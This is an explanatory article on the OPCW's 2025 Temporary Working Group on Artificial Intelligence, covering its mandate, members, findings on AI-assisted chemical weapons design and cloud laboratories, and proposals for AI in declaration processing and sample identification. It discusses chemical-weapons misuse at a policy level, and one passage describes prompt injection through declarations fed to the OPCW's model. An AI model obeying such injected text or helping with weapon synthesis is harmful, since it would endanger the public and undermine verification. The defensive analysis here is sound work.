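# The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence

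## How the working group was set up, what it was asked and who sat on it, 2012 to 2025

The Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence was a panel of 15 experts that advised the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from January to December 2025. The OPCW, based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, asked the panel to study how artificial intelligence (AI) might help someone make a chemical weapon and how it might help the OPCW detect or prevent that. The panel's final report, with 16 recommendations, appeared in March 2026.

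### The Convention and the OPCW

The Convention entered into force in 1997. It was the first multilateral treaty to abolish a whole class of weapons of mass destruction (Hotchkiss and Clapham, *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*). It has 193 member countries, called States Parties. Those that declared stockpiles of chemical weapons have destroyed all of them under OPCW verification. Much of the OPCW's routine work now concerns the civilian chemical industry, where many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses.

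The Convention sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called Schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, which have almost no civilian use. Schedules 2 and 3 contain toxic chemicals and precursors (the ingredients used to make them) that industry uses more widely. Each State Party regularly sends the OPCW declarations, which are reports covering the sites that make, process or consume these chemicals, its imports and exports of them, and plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

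OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) reports a talk to the working group by Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, on how staff use the declarations. Staff check each declaration for internal consistency, compare it with earlier years, and match one country's reported exports against another's reported imports, though the two often disagree. Inspectors then visit a small share of the declared sites each year, chosen by risk or at random depending on the type of site.

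The system has gaps that predate AI. Almost a third of States Parties have no national law to enforce their obligations, and Browne said this leads to significant underreporting, including by countries with sizeable chemical industries. Although the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, the reporting duties depend on the Schedules and on quantity thresholds, so a newly invented poison made in small batches could fall outside them. This is one reason the OPCW is concerned about a technology that speeds up the design and production of chemicals.

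All States Parties meet once a year in a conference. Between conferences, an Executive Council of elected States Parties supervises the Secretariat, the permanent staff led by the Director-General. A Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) of 25 independent experts from every region advises the Director-General and, through him, the States Parties. Günter Povoden, an Austrian army officer who chaired the board in 2024, described its advice as impartial and free from political influence, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024).

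The Director-General can create a temporary working group when a subject needs more depth than the board can give it. He draws up its terms of reference (its objective, questions and duration) in consultation with the group's chair. Members come from both the board and outside. They meet several times, often over two years, and then present their findings to the board and the Director-General. The group can only advise; the Director-General or the States Parties make any decisions about money, staff or the treaty. Hotchkiss and Clapham list six earlier groups since 2011, on subjects such as biotoxins and chemical forensics (working out where a chemical came from).

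### How AI reached the agenda

The working group's *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026) traces the SAB's interest in AI to 2012, when the board wrote its report for the Third Review Conference, one of the special sessions that States Parties hold every five years to review the Convention. The passage it cites is about growing chemical databases and wider data sharing rather than AI itself. AI came up by name at a 2017 workshop in Brazil on new technologies. In 2018 the board gave a full section of its next review report to big data, informatics and AI, and recommended that it and the Secretariat keep assessing these fields.

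In June 2022 the board held a two-day workshop on AI in drug discovery, laboratory automation and the planning of chemical syntheses. In its 2023 report to the Fifth Review Conference, it called for close monitoring of both the opportunities and the risks of AI-assisted chemistry. So for a decade the board had mostly advised monitoring AI. The move from monitoring to a dedicated working group took less than three months in 2024.

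It began on 22 and 23 April, when Arias brought ten experts, two of them SAB members, to the OPCW to explain what AI could do in chemistry and where it was heading. AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental body concerned with existential risks from AI, names IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. Staff from all three companies later joined the working group or spoke to it.

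When the SAB met at the end of May, its members agreed that a more thorough review of AI's effect on chemistry would be useful and recommended that Arias set up a working group. Because AI was advancing quickly and affecting many sciences, they advised him to draft the terms of reference carefully, ideally after a scoping workshop, and to include both AI specialists and people from other disciplines. They also discussed cheaper options, such as borrowing technical experts for short periods or commissioning a futures study. They thought the OPCW should be plain about what AI cannot do, since a computer can propose a route to a new compound but making it still takes expertise and materials.

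In late June Arias spoke at a conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction. *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons* (Stickings, 2024) reported his warning that AI poses a "high risk" at a time of global tensions. Less than two weeks later Arias announced the working group to the Executive Council in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 106th Session* (OPCW, 2024).

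Before the group started work, Morocco and the OPCW held the first global conference on AI and the Convention in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024. The final report counts 190 participants from 46 States Parties, while a press release issued with Morocco (OPCW, 2024) gives 200. They came from governments, international organisations, universities and the chemical industry. According to OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), one theme was that every region should have access to the benefits of AI and that developing countries could use it to carry out the Convention better.

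### What the Director-General asked

The terms of reference set one objective for the working group: to understand what AI means for the purpose of the Convention, and to find the risks and opportunities it creates for carrying the treaty out. Arias wanted a summary of the state of the art, and of the progress likely in the near term, in six technical areas:

- predicting how to synthesise a chemical, including by retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from the target molecule to simpler starting materials;
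- automated and remote synthesis and production of chemicals;
- the curation, protection and reliability of data;
- predicting and generating data about chemicals, such as their properties and their spectra (the patterns by which instruments identify them);
- combining data from several sensors to improve detection and analysis;
- simulation and training.

The group had to answer three questions about each area. What can people do now, for good or ill, that they could not do before? What obstacles limit further progress, and which will probably remain? Which non-technical factors could speed up or slow the technology's adoption?

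Six more questions concerned the Convention and the OPCW directly:

- Which warning signs could reveal the misuse of an AI system?
- Which applications are mature enough for the OPCW to use?
- How will the chemical industry change as it builds AI into production?
- How might AI help or hinder verification?
- Which existing safeguards and governance frameworks for AI could prevent misuse, either as they stand or with further work?
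- How can the OPCW promote responsible use of AI?

The group had to draw on all this to list short- and long-term actions for making good use of AI and for reducing its risks or, at a minimum, monitoring them closely. Members could also take up other applications of AI they thought relevant, and Arias could send them further questions through the SAB.

The brief covers AI as a tool for the OPCW at least as much as AI as a threat. Data management, sensors and training largely concern the OPCW's own work, and only two of the six questions on the Convention directly address misuse. Arias did not ask directly whether the Schedules or the reporting thresholds need to change, which is for States Parties to decide.

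The Director-General gave the group one year, starting on 1 January 2025, while earlier groups had often had two. The group's chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, linked the short mandate to continuing developments in the field when she briefed the SAB, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). At the end of the year, he and the SAB were to review the work and decide whether the group should continue and, if so, whether to revise its terms.

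### The members

Müller-Buschbaum was a member of the SAB and works for the consulting and technology company Accenture in Germany. Her vice-chair, Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco, uses generative AI to design drug molecules. Two other members of the group, Keunhong Jeong and Imee Su Martinez, also sat on the SAB. Jeong, then at the Korea Military Academy, develops methods for identifying unknown toxic chemicals. Martinez, of the University of the Philippines Diliman, chaired the board's session in April 2025.

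Eight of the 15 members, including Mousannif and Martinez, worked at universities. Most of the other six were chemists who use AI or automation in their research. Jason Hein (University of British Columbia) builds self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out. Matthew Gaunt (Cambridge) runs large numbers of small reactions in parallel to discover new chemistry and collect data. Anneli Kruve (Stockholm) uses machine learning to identify toxic compounds in water samples, and José Medina-Franco (National Autonomous University of Mexico) maps the relations between families of molecules. Roy Forbes (Witwatersrand) studies catalysts and works to widen access to AI computing in Africa. Anya Gryn'ova was at the University of Birmingham.

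Povoden, who had chaired the SAB when it recommended the group, came from the Austrian army's centre for defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tongning Wu came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which supports AI development in China. The remaining three were Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind; Arthur Li of Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning syntheses; and Molly Strausbaugh of CAS, the American Chemical Society division that compiles databases of chemicals and reactions.

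The OPCW says in its final report that the members represented 14 States Parties, but their listed employers are in only 12 countries. The OPCW probably counted nationalities. In slides about the report, OPCW (2026) describes Kuiper as "of Australia", but the membership list gives his employer as Google DeepMind in the United Kingdom.

The members from companies knew the products first-hand. Kuiper briefed the others on the strengths and weaknesses of current language models, and his colleague Joana Iljazi explained how Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous uses. Some members' employers also had a commercial stake in the tools under study. In April the group heard from molecule.one, a Polish company that launched its planning software in partnership with CAS in 2023. In June a Chemical.AI scientist presented the company's synthesis planner and its potential for misuse, as OPCW's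 *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records.

The group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of vendors of such software, encourage them to guard against misuse, and explore such tools for its own work. The report could therefore bring a vendor both a new customer and closer scrutiny. The whole group had to agree on every recommendation, so no member could add one alone and any member could block one.

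### The working year

After an informal online meeting in January, 13 of the 15 members met in The Hague from 9 to 11 April 2025. They divided the six technical areas among four subgroups, the first of which was the largest.

| Subgroup | Subject | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthesis and retrosynthesis; automated and remote production | Michael Kuiper |
| 2 | Data curation, protection and reliability | Molly Strausbaugh, then Roy Forbes |
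| 3 | Prediction of properties and spectra; combining sensor data | Keunhong Jeong |
| 4 | Simulation and training | Günter Povoden |

The second meeting took place in Shanghai from 24 to 26 June, at a centre for AI cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that also includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. Wu's organisations hosted the meeting, and he opened it with a talk on China's AI industry and its rules for generative AI. By then Forbes had taken over Subgroup 2 from Strausbaugh, who stayed on as a member. The week before the meeting, the OPCW and China had held a separate workshop in Shanghai on AI and chemical safety, for 39 participants from 28 States Parties.

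The group held its third meeting, from 16 to 18 September, at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology, where the OPCW has its laboratory and prepares inspection equipment. The final report, however, places this meeting at headquarters. Mousannif chaired because Müller-Buschbaum could not attend, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Hein and Gaunt, who both run automated experiments, appear on the attendance list only for April. Neither was present in person when the subgroup leads presented their draft recommendations, though the group also met online every two weeks from March to November.

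During the year the members heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from members of the group and three from Secretariat staff. The staff described what inspectors and verification officers need and the limits they work under. Under the terms of reference, guest speakers were to come from all regions. The invited speakers came from Africa, Asia, Latin America, North America and Europe, and about half were based in Europe. The European Union and the United States helped to pay for the work, although the summary of the Shanghai meeting acknowledges funding only from the European Union.

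In September the members accepted the draft recommendations as a starting point and agreed to remove duplicates and conflicting wording over the following weeks. Each subgroup then wrote its part of the report. Key members met in December to merge the parts into one document for the full group to approve by consensus.

The group disclosed in an annex that it had used AI to prepare the report. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, combined members' contributions into draft text and helped them keep track of many documents over several months. Members also used an image generator, Nano Banana, for first versions of the illustrations, which people then redrew or restyled by hand. Human experts supplied the specialist knowledge, checked quality and took the final decisions. The members wrote that people and AI together had produced better work than either could have alone, and they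 offered their experience as a lesson for the Secretariat. The annex contains no comparison or error count to support that judgement, so it is best read as the members' impression.

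## What the working group found about misuse of AI in chemistry

Most of the working group's findings on misuse come from Subgroup 1, which studied synthesis planning and automated laboratories. The subgroup concluded that AI makes it easier to design a toxic chemical and could in time make it easier to produce one. The evidence is much stronger for design than for production.

### How AI could lower the barriers

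The OPCW's final report starts with why chemical weapons have been hard to make. A producer needs ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. They also need skills that chemists mostly learn in the lab, such as working out why a reaction failed or how to repeat one on a larger scale.

Software can now do parts of this work. Design tools propose new molecules with the properties a user asks for, and synthesis planners suggest how to make a given molecule. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can link these tasks together and try several approaches at once. The user therefore needs less expertise to make a plan.

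Anyone carrying out the plan used to need their own laboratory. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions through a website, and robots at the provider's site run the experiment at any hour, so the customers never handle the chemicals. Some self-driving laboratories, where AI also chooses the experiments, accept remote users too.

Governments look for weapons programmes partly by watching who buys certain chemicals and equipment. Someone who works through a remote laboratory may buy neither, so purchase records may miss them. The working group's members expect more of the warning signs to appear in digital records, such as who opened an account, what they asked a planning tool and which jobs they sent to a laboratory.

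Each of these tools affects different barriers, and none removes them all.

| Tool | What it makes easier | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | Finding candidate toxic molecules | Confirming their effects; making them |
| Synthesis planning | Finding a possible way to make a molecule | Judging whether the plan works; ingredients; laboratory work; larger quantities |
| AI agents | Coordinating and revising a plan | Everything physical, unless the agent has access to an automated laboratory |
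| Cloud laboratories | Access to equipment and routine laboratory work | Passing the provider's checks, where they exist; handling toxic products; larger quantities |
| Self-driving laboratories | Choosing and adjusting experiments | Setting up the system; ingredients; handling toxic products; larger quantities |

### The evidence on design and planning

The best-known evidence dates from March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) showed that software for finding medicines could also find poisons. The team redirected a commercial drug-discovery model, which generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, including some related to known chemical warfare agents. The team did not make the molecules, and the study did not establish how many would be as toxic as predicted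 or how many a chemist could make.

Subgroup 1 called this gap a bottleneck at its June 2025 meeting, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). Only experiments can confirm what a new molecule does. The members saw this as a limit on misuse and a possible point of control, since people become easier to detect when they move from the computer to the laboratory.

The subgroup's view of synthesis planning became more cautious during the year. In April its members agreed that synthesis planning was "largely a solved problem", according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). In June they reviewed several publicly available planners and found that these typically pointed users to methods already in the scientific literature. Finding a new way to make a complex molecule took more sophisticated software, and judging whether the result would work still took deep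 expertise. The two assessments are compatible if "solved" refers to molecules that chemists already know how to make, for which a planner mainly saves time.

Two speakers in June explained why software still has difficulty planning harder syntheses. Ning Xia of Chemical.AI said that it performs well for syntheses of up to about ten steps but struggles with longer ones. Bartosz Grzybowski, a chemist who develops such software in Poland and South Korea, compared the task with chess. A chess program chooses among a small number of well-defined moves, whereas chemistry has more than 100,000 types of reaction, and whether one works depends on the molecules involved. Software can learn only part of this from published papers because chemists seldom report failed reactions.

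Both speakers also thought AI threatened the present system of controls. Xia warned that AI would multiply the ways to produce chemical weapons, making starting materials harder to regulate. Grzybowski made a similar point about illicit drugs, where regulators control only a small share of the chemicals that a producer could use.

The most direct test of planning tools came from Mariella Steinöcker, who had recently completed a master's thesis at the Vienna University of Technology with the Austrian military centre where Povoden works. She wanted to know what a non-state group could achieve with AI and a basic laboratory. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that she used six tools to look for ways to make two ingredients of recently scheduled chemicals. The tools produced 34 routes, and she tried four of them in the laboratory.

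Some reactions gave the intended product, while others failed because she could not reproduce them, because the technical standard was too low or because the AI was wrong. Several of the 34 proposals would in principle have needed only basic laboratory skills, which she considered a security concern, though many involved hazardous chemicals. The experiments show that some AI-generated plans work in practice, but four attempts are too few to give a success rate, and they covered ingredients rather than finished weapons. Subgroup 1's chapter of the final report does not mention the thesis.

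General-purpose models can help in a different way, by explaining and adapting a plan in conversation. Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind told the group in April 2025 that leading models already scored above expert level on some graduate-level science tests and that meaningful improvements were arriving within weeks. Her team first works out how someone might misuse a model, then tests the model against set limits and adds protections such as filtering its training data and watching for patterns of malicious use. Members worried that models could help someone make or obtain chemical weapons. Iljazi and others replied that recent models resisted such requests better than earlier ones, but that gaps remained.

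The working group also expects agents to reduce the expertise a user needs, although its final report cites no source for its description of agents. Later research at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives this expectation some support. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents built on large language models. The agents could choose specialist biological software and begin to operate it, which could help people who lack the training to use it themselves. The study covers only the first steps of using biological tools, so Lee and colleagues recommend testing whether agents can produce designs. A similar test with chemistry software would be more relevant to the Convention.

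### The evidence on automated laboratories

There are still few cloud laboratories. The working group's final report cites *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors* (Lee, Persaud and colleagues, RAND, 2025), which identified 15 organisations that run them, but notes that public information on their number remains limited. The Effective Altruism Forum post *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* cites RAND's work and warns that exaggerating the danger could alienate people whose help biosecurity needs. The small number of providers also makes outreach easier, since the OPCW could contact all those that RAND found.

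The speakers described automation as far less reliable than its marketing suggests. Stanisław Jastrzębski of molecule.one, the Polish planning company, estimated that 30% to 50% of reactions fail. If each step failed independently, an unattended five-step synthesis would succeed about one time in six at a 30% failure rate, and about one time in 32 at 50%. An experienced chemist can notice and correct a failure, but an automated system needs software to do so. Jastrzębski considers this software, rather than the robots, the main part of what is missing. Matthew Gaunt, the Cambridge chemist in the group, said that truly predictive models of chemistry were decades away.

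Jason Hein gave the strongest example on the other side. In his laboratory in British Columbia, a first-year undergraduate completed a complex synthesis on an automated reactor that gave warnings, such as when the student was adding a chemical too fast. Luke Rogers of On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described software that guides non-experts step by step through making medicines. In both cases the equipment supplied skill that the operator lacked, but experts had designed the process beforehand. Hein expects self-driving laboratories to remain specialised equipment in shared facilities.

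By September, the members of Subgroup 1 agreed that cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up meant that people still had to be substantially involved in making and handling toxic chemicals, which limited the immediate risk of misuse. In the final report, they write that automated laboratories are most common in advanced research and are spreading, but they do not repeat the judgement about immediate risk. That judgement will probably hold for longer than those about software, because better models do not make toxic chemicals safer to handle.

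Cloud laboratories also complicate export controls, the national rules on sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) counts them among several new kinds of biotechnology company that pose such problems. A single job can involve both shipping materials and transferring technical knowledge over the internet, possibly between countries with different rules. SIPRI argues that the companies and authorities concerned need to be aware of the risk to manage it.

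### What the OPCW could do about misuse

The working group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The OPCW cannot license a planning tool or order a cloud laboratory to check its customers, but it can offer expertise on chemical weapons, bring companies and governments together, and advise States Parties, which can pass laws. Four of the recommendations rely on these means.

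**Automated laboratories (Recommendation 2).** The OPCW would formally monitor the field and build its own ability to assess it through regular contact with developers, periodic technical reviews and practical exercises. For example, it could ask a willing provider to run harmless test orders and see whether staff notice the ones designed to look suspicious. It could also encourage providers to check who their customers are, know which chemicals are controlled and have a procedure for suspicious requests. The working group takes these measures from SIPRI's work. All of this depends on the provider's cooperation. A government would need its own legislation to make such checks compulsory.

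Under Recommendation 4, the Secretariat would keep a current list of companies and projects that offer AI for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The list would record how people get access and what safeguards exist, so that staff could decide whom to approach first. Persuasion is most likely to work with companies that run their tools online and can see who uses them, and will achieve less with downloaded software, because the developer no longer controls its use. The working group does not say whether the list would be public. The OPCW would do better to keep the entries for tools without safeguards internal, since publishing them could help people who want to misuse them.

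Under Recommendation 5, the OPCW would form partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and scientific journals. Members of its education advisory board did similar work when they helped to develop The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. Journals are useful partners because editors can ask for changes before a paper appears, and the OPCW could advise them on manuscripts that raise concerns about chemical weapons. In April, Teodoro Laino of IBM proposed borrowing coordinated disclosure from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a weakness tell those able to fix it before they tell the public. The recommendation does not include such a procedure, though a partnership could create one.

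The working group recommends that the OPCW develop a list of indicators, possibly through workshops with experts from States Parties, to help national authorities recognise deliberate or accidental misuse (Recommendation 6). It suggests four initial indicators, each of which also describes some legitimate research.

| Suggested indicator | Legitimate work that could look the same |
|---|---|
| Obtaining or making scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate context | Research on antidotes, detectors, pesticides or very potent medicines |
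| Unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms | Toxicology research; automated searches that send thousands of queries |
| Anonymous access to software for sensitive queries | A drug company protecting an unpatented molecule |
| Rapid development of new ingredients or intermediate products | The normal output of a self-driving laboratory |

An observer who did not know the purpose of Steinöcker's thesis would have matched it to at least the first indicator. Context therefore matters more than the activity, and a platform can judge context only if it knows who its users are and why they are asking.

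Real misuse is rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose one user in 100,000 has hostile aims, and a screening system catches every such user but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each hostile one. The indicators are therefore better suited to deciding whom to ask for more information than to accusing anyone. Combining several indicators with a check of the user's identity would reduce the number of innocent people flagged.

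The recommendation is addressed to national authorities, but the companies that run the platforms hold most of the relevant records. The working group does not propose a way for these companies to report suspicious users. The OPCW could help by asking each State Party to name a contact point and giving companies the list.

### Should the OPCW search for new threats itself?

Under Recommendation 14, the Secretariat would explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents. The mapping could cover new ways of making known agents, especially from ingredients not listed in the Schedules, and properties that matter for protection and detection, such as toxicity and stability.

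The reason for doing this is that the Schedules don't cover every potential agent. The working group writes that thousands of relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. If the OPCW waits for an attack to reveal one of them, its inspectors may lack suitable detectors and protective equipment. This problem already exists for listed chemicals. States Parties added four entries to Schedule 1 in 2020, and public information about these substances is still scarce. Predictions could give staff a first indication of whether their current procedures would be adequate and help States Parties decide what to add to the Schedules next.

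In June, Subgroup 1 found that when nobody knows which chemical an adversary has in mind, AI produces large, vague sets of possibilities that experts cannot easily rank or test. Its members concluded that such tools depend on good intelligence about specific compounds. Mapping everything that might be dangerous could therefore take a great deal of work and still miss the actual threat.

A map that ranked the threats well would be dangerous to hold, because a thief or a disloyal employee could use it to find chemicals that current controls miss. Using it to close a gap in the Schedules would also carry a risk, because the OPCW would have to show States Parties why a chemical belongs there, and the evidence would then reach many more people.

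The final report sets no handling rules for these results. Its general rules for AI at the OPCW include computers isolated from outside networks, strict access controls and a record of who has seen what, but the members wrote these mainly to protect States Parties' confidential data. They do not cover who could authorise a search, whether staff should keep the routes it finds, or when to inform governments. The Secretariat would need to answer these questions before it started, and it has time to do so because the recommendation is only to "explore the utility" of such tools. It could begin with the properties of chemicals already on Schedule 1, which would help inspectors without creating a list of new weapons. The search for new production routes carries the most risk and should wait for specific rules.

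### How fully the report answers the Director-General's questions

In the final report, the members name the traditional barriers and explain how AI might lower some of them, but they do not say which will probably remain. Their meeting summaries are more informative on this point and include Jastrzębski's failure rates, Gaunt's estimate of decades, and the subgroup's own points about cost, safety and scale. Someone who read only the final report could think the near-term risk is higher than the members had said it was in September.

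The group answered the question about changes in industry least fully. The members describe growing use of AI and automation and cite a review that found the future of self-driving laboratories hard to predict. They do not examine how smaller and more flexible production would affect declarations, although Browne had warned in April that such production could fall below the reporting thresholds.

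The working group answers the question about warning signs with four indicators, which nobody has yet tested on real records. For existing safeguards, it lists international initiatives and three measures that vendors could take: verifying users, blocking dangerous requests and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. It draws these largely from work on biology and gives no evidence of how well they work in chemistry. The members also suggested that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards for preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry, but did not make this a recommendation.

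## What the working group proposed for verification, detection and training

Recommendations 7 to 13 concern the OPCW's own work, and the most detailed of them deals with declarations. About 90 States Parties submit these, in any of the OPCW's six official languages, and they can run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these countries use non-standard formats, including printed pages, handwriting and various electronic files, so Secretariat staff have to type in the data, which the OPCW's final report describes as slow and prone to copying errors. The archives also hold a large amount of undigitised paper and poor scans, so staff cannot easily search almost three decades of declarations for mistakes or trends.

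Under Recommendation 7, the Secretariat would build or buy a system that turns declarations into a searchable database, with experts checking every record.

### How the system would handle a declaration

Suppose a State Party sends a printed declaration in Spanish. Staff scan it, and software converts the images to text and translates it into English. A reviewer with professional command of both languages then checks the translation. Chemical names need particular care because a compound's name can vary between languages and naming systems.

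The software then extracts details such as the site, chemical and quantity into separate database fields. An expert checks these entries against the original, corrects any errors and approves the record. Staff can then search by meaning as well as exact wording, so a query about organophosphorus chemical weapons would also find a passage on nerve agents. An audit trail shows when the declaration arrived, who checked each step and who has viewed the data since.

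At every stage, the system must follow what the members call the "as-declared" rule and preserve what the State Party wrote, including typing errors, inconsistencies and ambiguities. Reviewers may correct the software's reading of a declaration but not the declaration itself. If a country writes 100 tonnes where it probably meant 10, the database must hold 100, and staff ask that country about it. A declaration is a government's formal statement, and software that corrected it could erase an inconsistency that staff need to see.

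The OPCW keeps sensitive data on an air-gapped network, and the new system would have to run there. Staff could not send declarations to a commercial model over the internet, so they would need a model that runs on the OPCW's own computers, and someone would have to transfer each update manually. The final report also allows for a "highly secure private cloud" but does not explain how that fits with physical isolation.

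Isolation guards against leaks to outside companies, but a declaration could still carry text across the air gap that tricks a language model into ignoring its instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The members therefore also call for screening what goes into the model, monitoring its behaviour and controlling who can use it.

### An example: two tonnes missing

The database would make it easier to compare countries' trade figures. For example, country A might declare that it exported 10 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical to country B, while B declares importing only 8 tonnes. The software would match the two entries and flag the difference. It could also show whether the two countries' figures had differed in earlier years. It would not change either figure, and a person would have to find out why they differ.

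| Possible explanation | What a person would check |
|---|---|
| The software misread a number | The scans of both declarations |
| Two tonnes left A in December and reached B in January | Shipping dates and the next year's declarations |
| A counted 10 tonnes of an 80% solution, and B counted only the chemical in it | How each government calculated its figure |
| Someone diverted two tonnes | Company records and explanations from both governments |

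The software cannot choose among these explanations from the two figures alone. A person must also decide whether the difference justifies a formal question to either government.

The Secretariat was already exploring blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter unnoticed, as a way to deal with transfer discrepancies. Browne described the pilot project at a meeting in April 2025. According to the OPCW's summary, she stressed that such tools would support existing processes and would not expand the Secretariat's mandate.

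Better data processing cannot detect a shipment that both A and B leave out of their declarations, because the software has nothing to compare. It would therefore do little about the underreporting that Browne described, except where a trading partner's figures reveal a discrepancy.

### The nuclear model for the system

The design is based largely on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors' department also receives reports in many formats and languages, some on paper. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA told the working group in September 2025 that an extraction tool now helps staff enter these reports and that a person verifies the results. The department was developing a similar tool for site maps. Staff already used AI every day to transcribe, translate and sort public information, but tools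 for analysing satellite images and surveillance recordings were still prototypes.

According to the OPCW's summary of his talk, Schneeweiss advised modest aims for AI, which he thought could make easy tasks more efficient rather than take the agency beyond what people can do. The IAEA leaves all decisions to human experts, and the working group adopted the same principle.

The IAEA precedent makes the proposal credible, since the agency is comparable to the OPCW and handles similar documents under similar secrecy. How much the OPCW would gain is unclear, because the final report gives no error rates or time savings from the IAEA. Experts would still have to check every record, so the system would save time only if checking were much faster than typing. That may be true for clear printed tables but not for handwriting.

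The members propose starting with a closely supervised pilot on a limited set of declarations. Following the IAEA's example, the Secretariat would test the software against documents with known contents and set an error rate that triggers a wider review. It should also time the work and include some of the poorest-quality documents, since a pilot on clean files would make the system look better than it is.

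The final report does not discuss the simpler remedy of persuading more States Parties to submit data in a standard electronic format. This would reduce new typing, though it would not digitise the archives. The working group's plans for helping States Parties could serve this purpose. Recommendation 15 includes training in data management, and Recommendation 16 would pair countries that are advanced in AI with less advanced ones, on the model of the OPCW's existing partnerships between laboratories.

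### Planning and choosing inspections

In Recommendation 8, the working group asks the Secretariat to review its verification work for other tasks that AI could improve. Examples include finding anomalies in declarations, drafting risk assessments for missions and studying satellite images to see whether a team can reach a site. Ildefonso CamposVelarde, who directs the OPCW's inspectors, and Tsholofelo Balci, an inspection team leader, said in April that the OPCW was exploring AI, drones and satellite images, but that budgets and confidentiality limited their use.

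Using AI to plan a mission is less contentious than using it to decide whom to inspect. The OPCW already considers risk when it selects some plants for inspection, along with location and the time since the last inspection. But Browne said that States Parties disagree on how to define risk or apply it in inspections. A program that ranked plants by risk would need a definition, and whoever wrote the definition would in effect settle part of that dispute. A ranking based on anomalies could also penalise countries for reporting in detail, because more detailed reports give the software more data in which to find anomalies.

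The working group did not try to resolve the disagreement. In their April 2026 briefing slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the Director-General and States Parties. Until States Parties agree on a definition, the Secretariat could use AI to flag errors in declarations and prepare for inspections without using it to choose sites.

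### Identifying a chemical that no library contains

Recommendation 9 concerns the samples that inspectors collect. An instrument measures a sample's spectrum. A mass spectrometer, for example, breaks molecules apart and records the masses of the pieces. Software then searches a library of known chemicals for a matching spectrum. If nobody has measured the chemical before, the search finds no match and an expert has to work out the structure from the spectrum.

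Two kinds of AI model could help. One, a structure-to-spectrum model, predicts a molecule's spectrum from its structure. Chemists can calculate some spectra from quantum mechanics, but neural networks can predict them orders of magnitude faster. The OPCW could therefore extend its spectral libraries to molecules that nobody has made, including possible relatives of known nerve agents.

Spectrum-to-structure models work in the other direction, proposing molecules that could explain a measured spectrum. MassGenie does this for mass spectra. Teodoro Laino's group at IBM built a model for infrared spectra, training it on simulated spectra and then refining it with measured ones. The group later combined infrared with other types of spectra to make the predictions more accurate.

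The two approaches are most useful together. For an unknown sample, a spectrum-to-structure model might produce five candidate structures. A structure-to-spectrum model could then predict the spectrum of each, and a chemist could rule out candidates whose predicted spectra match the sample's poorly. A laboratory would still want to measure a real specimen of the best candidate to confirm the identity.

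That last step matters because closely related molecules can have very similar spectra, and a library of millions of predicted patterns creates more opportunities for a false match than a library of thousands of measured ones. Samples from a suspected attack are even harder to analyse because they often contain breakdown products mixed with whatever else was on the ground. Subgroup 3 also warned that someone could design a toxic chemical whose spectrum an AI system would mistake for that of a harmless one.

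An OPCW finding may support an accusation against a government, so the evidence must withstand challenge. The members want the Secretariat to test any AI model against reference standards with the OPCW's designated laboratories, which are outside laboratories it approves to analyse samples.

Other models predict a chemical's properties, such as vapour pressure, which indicates how readily a substance evaporates. Vapour pressure affects how long the substance stays on the ground, whether people are likely to inhale it and which detectors and protective equipment inspectors need. Estimates are useful when few laboratories have measured a chemical because it is too new or too dangerous, as with the 2020 additions to Schedule 1.

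The evidence on toxicity is weaker than the OPCW's final report implies. The members write that predictions are often more accurate than animal tests are reproducible, citing a 2018 study by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues. The software in that study predicted a chemical's toxicity from its similarity to chemicals with known effects. Its balanced accuracy averaged 87% across nine kinds of toxicity test, while the animal tests were on average 81% reproducible.

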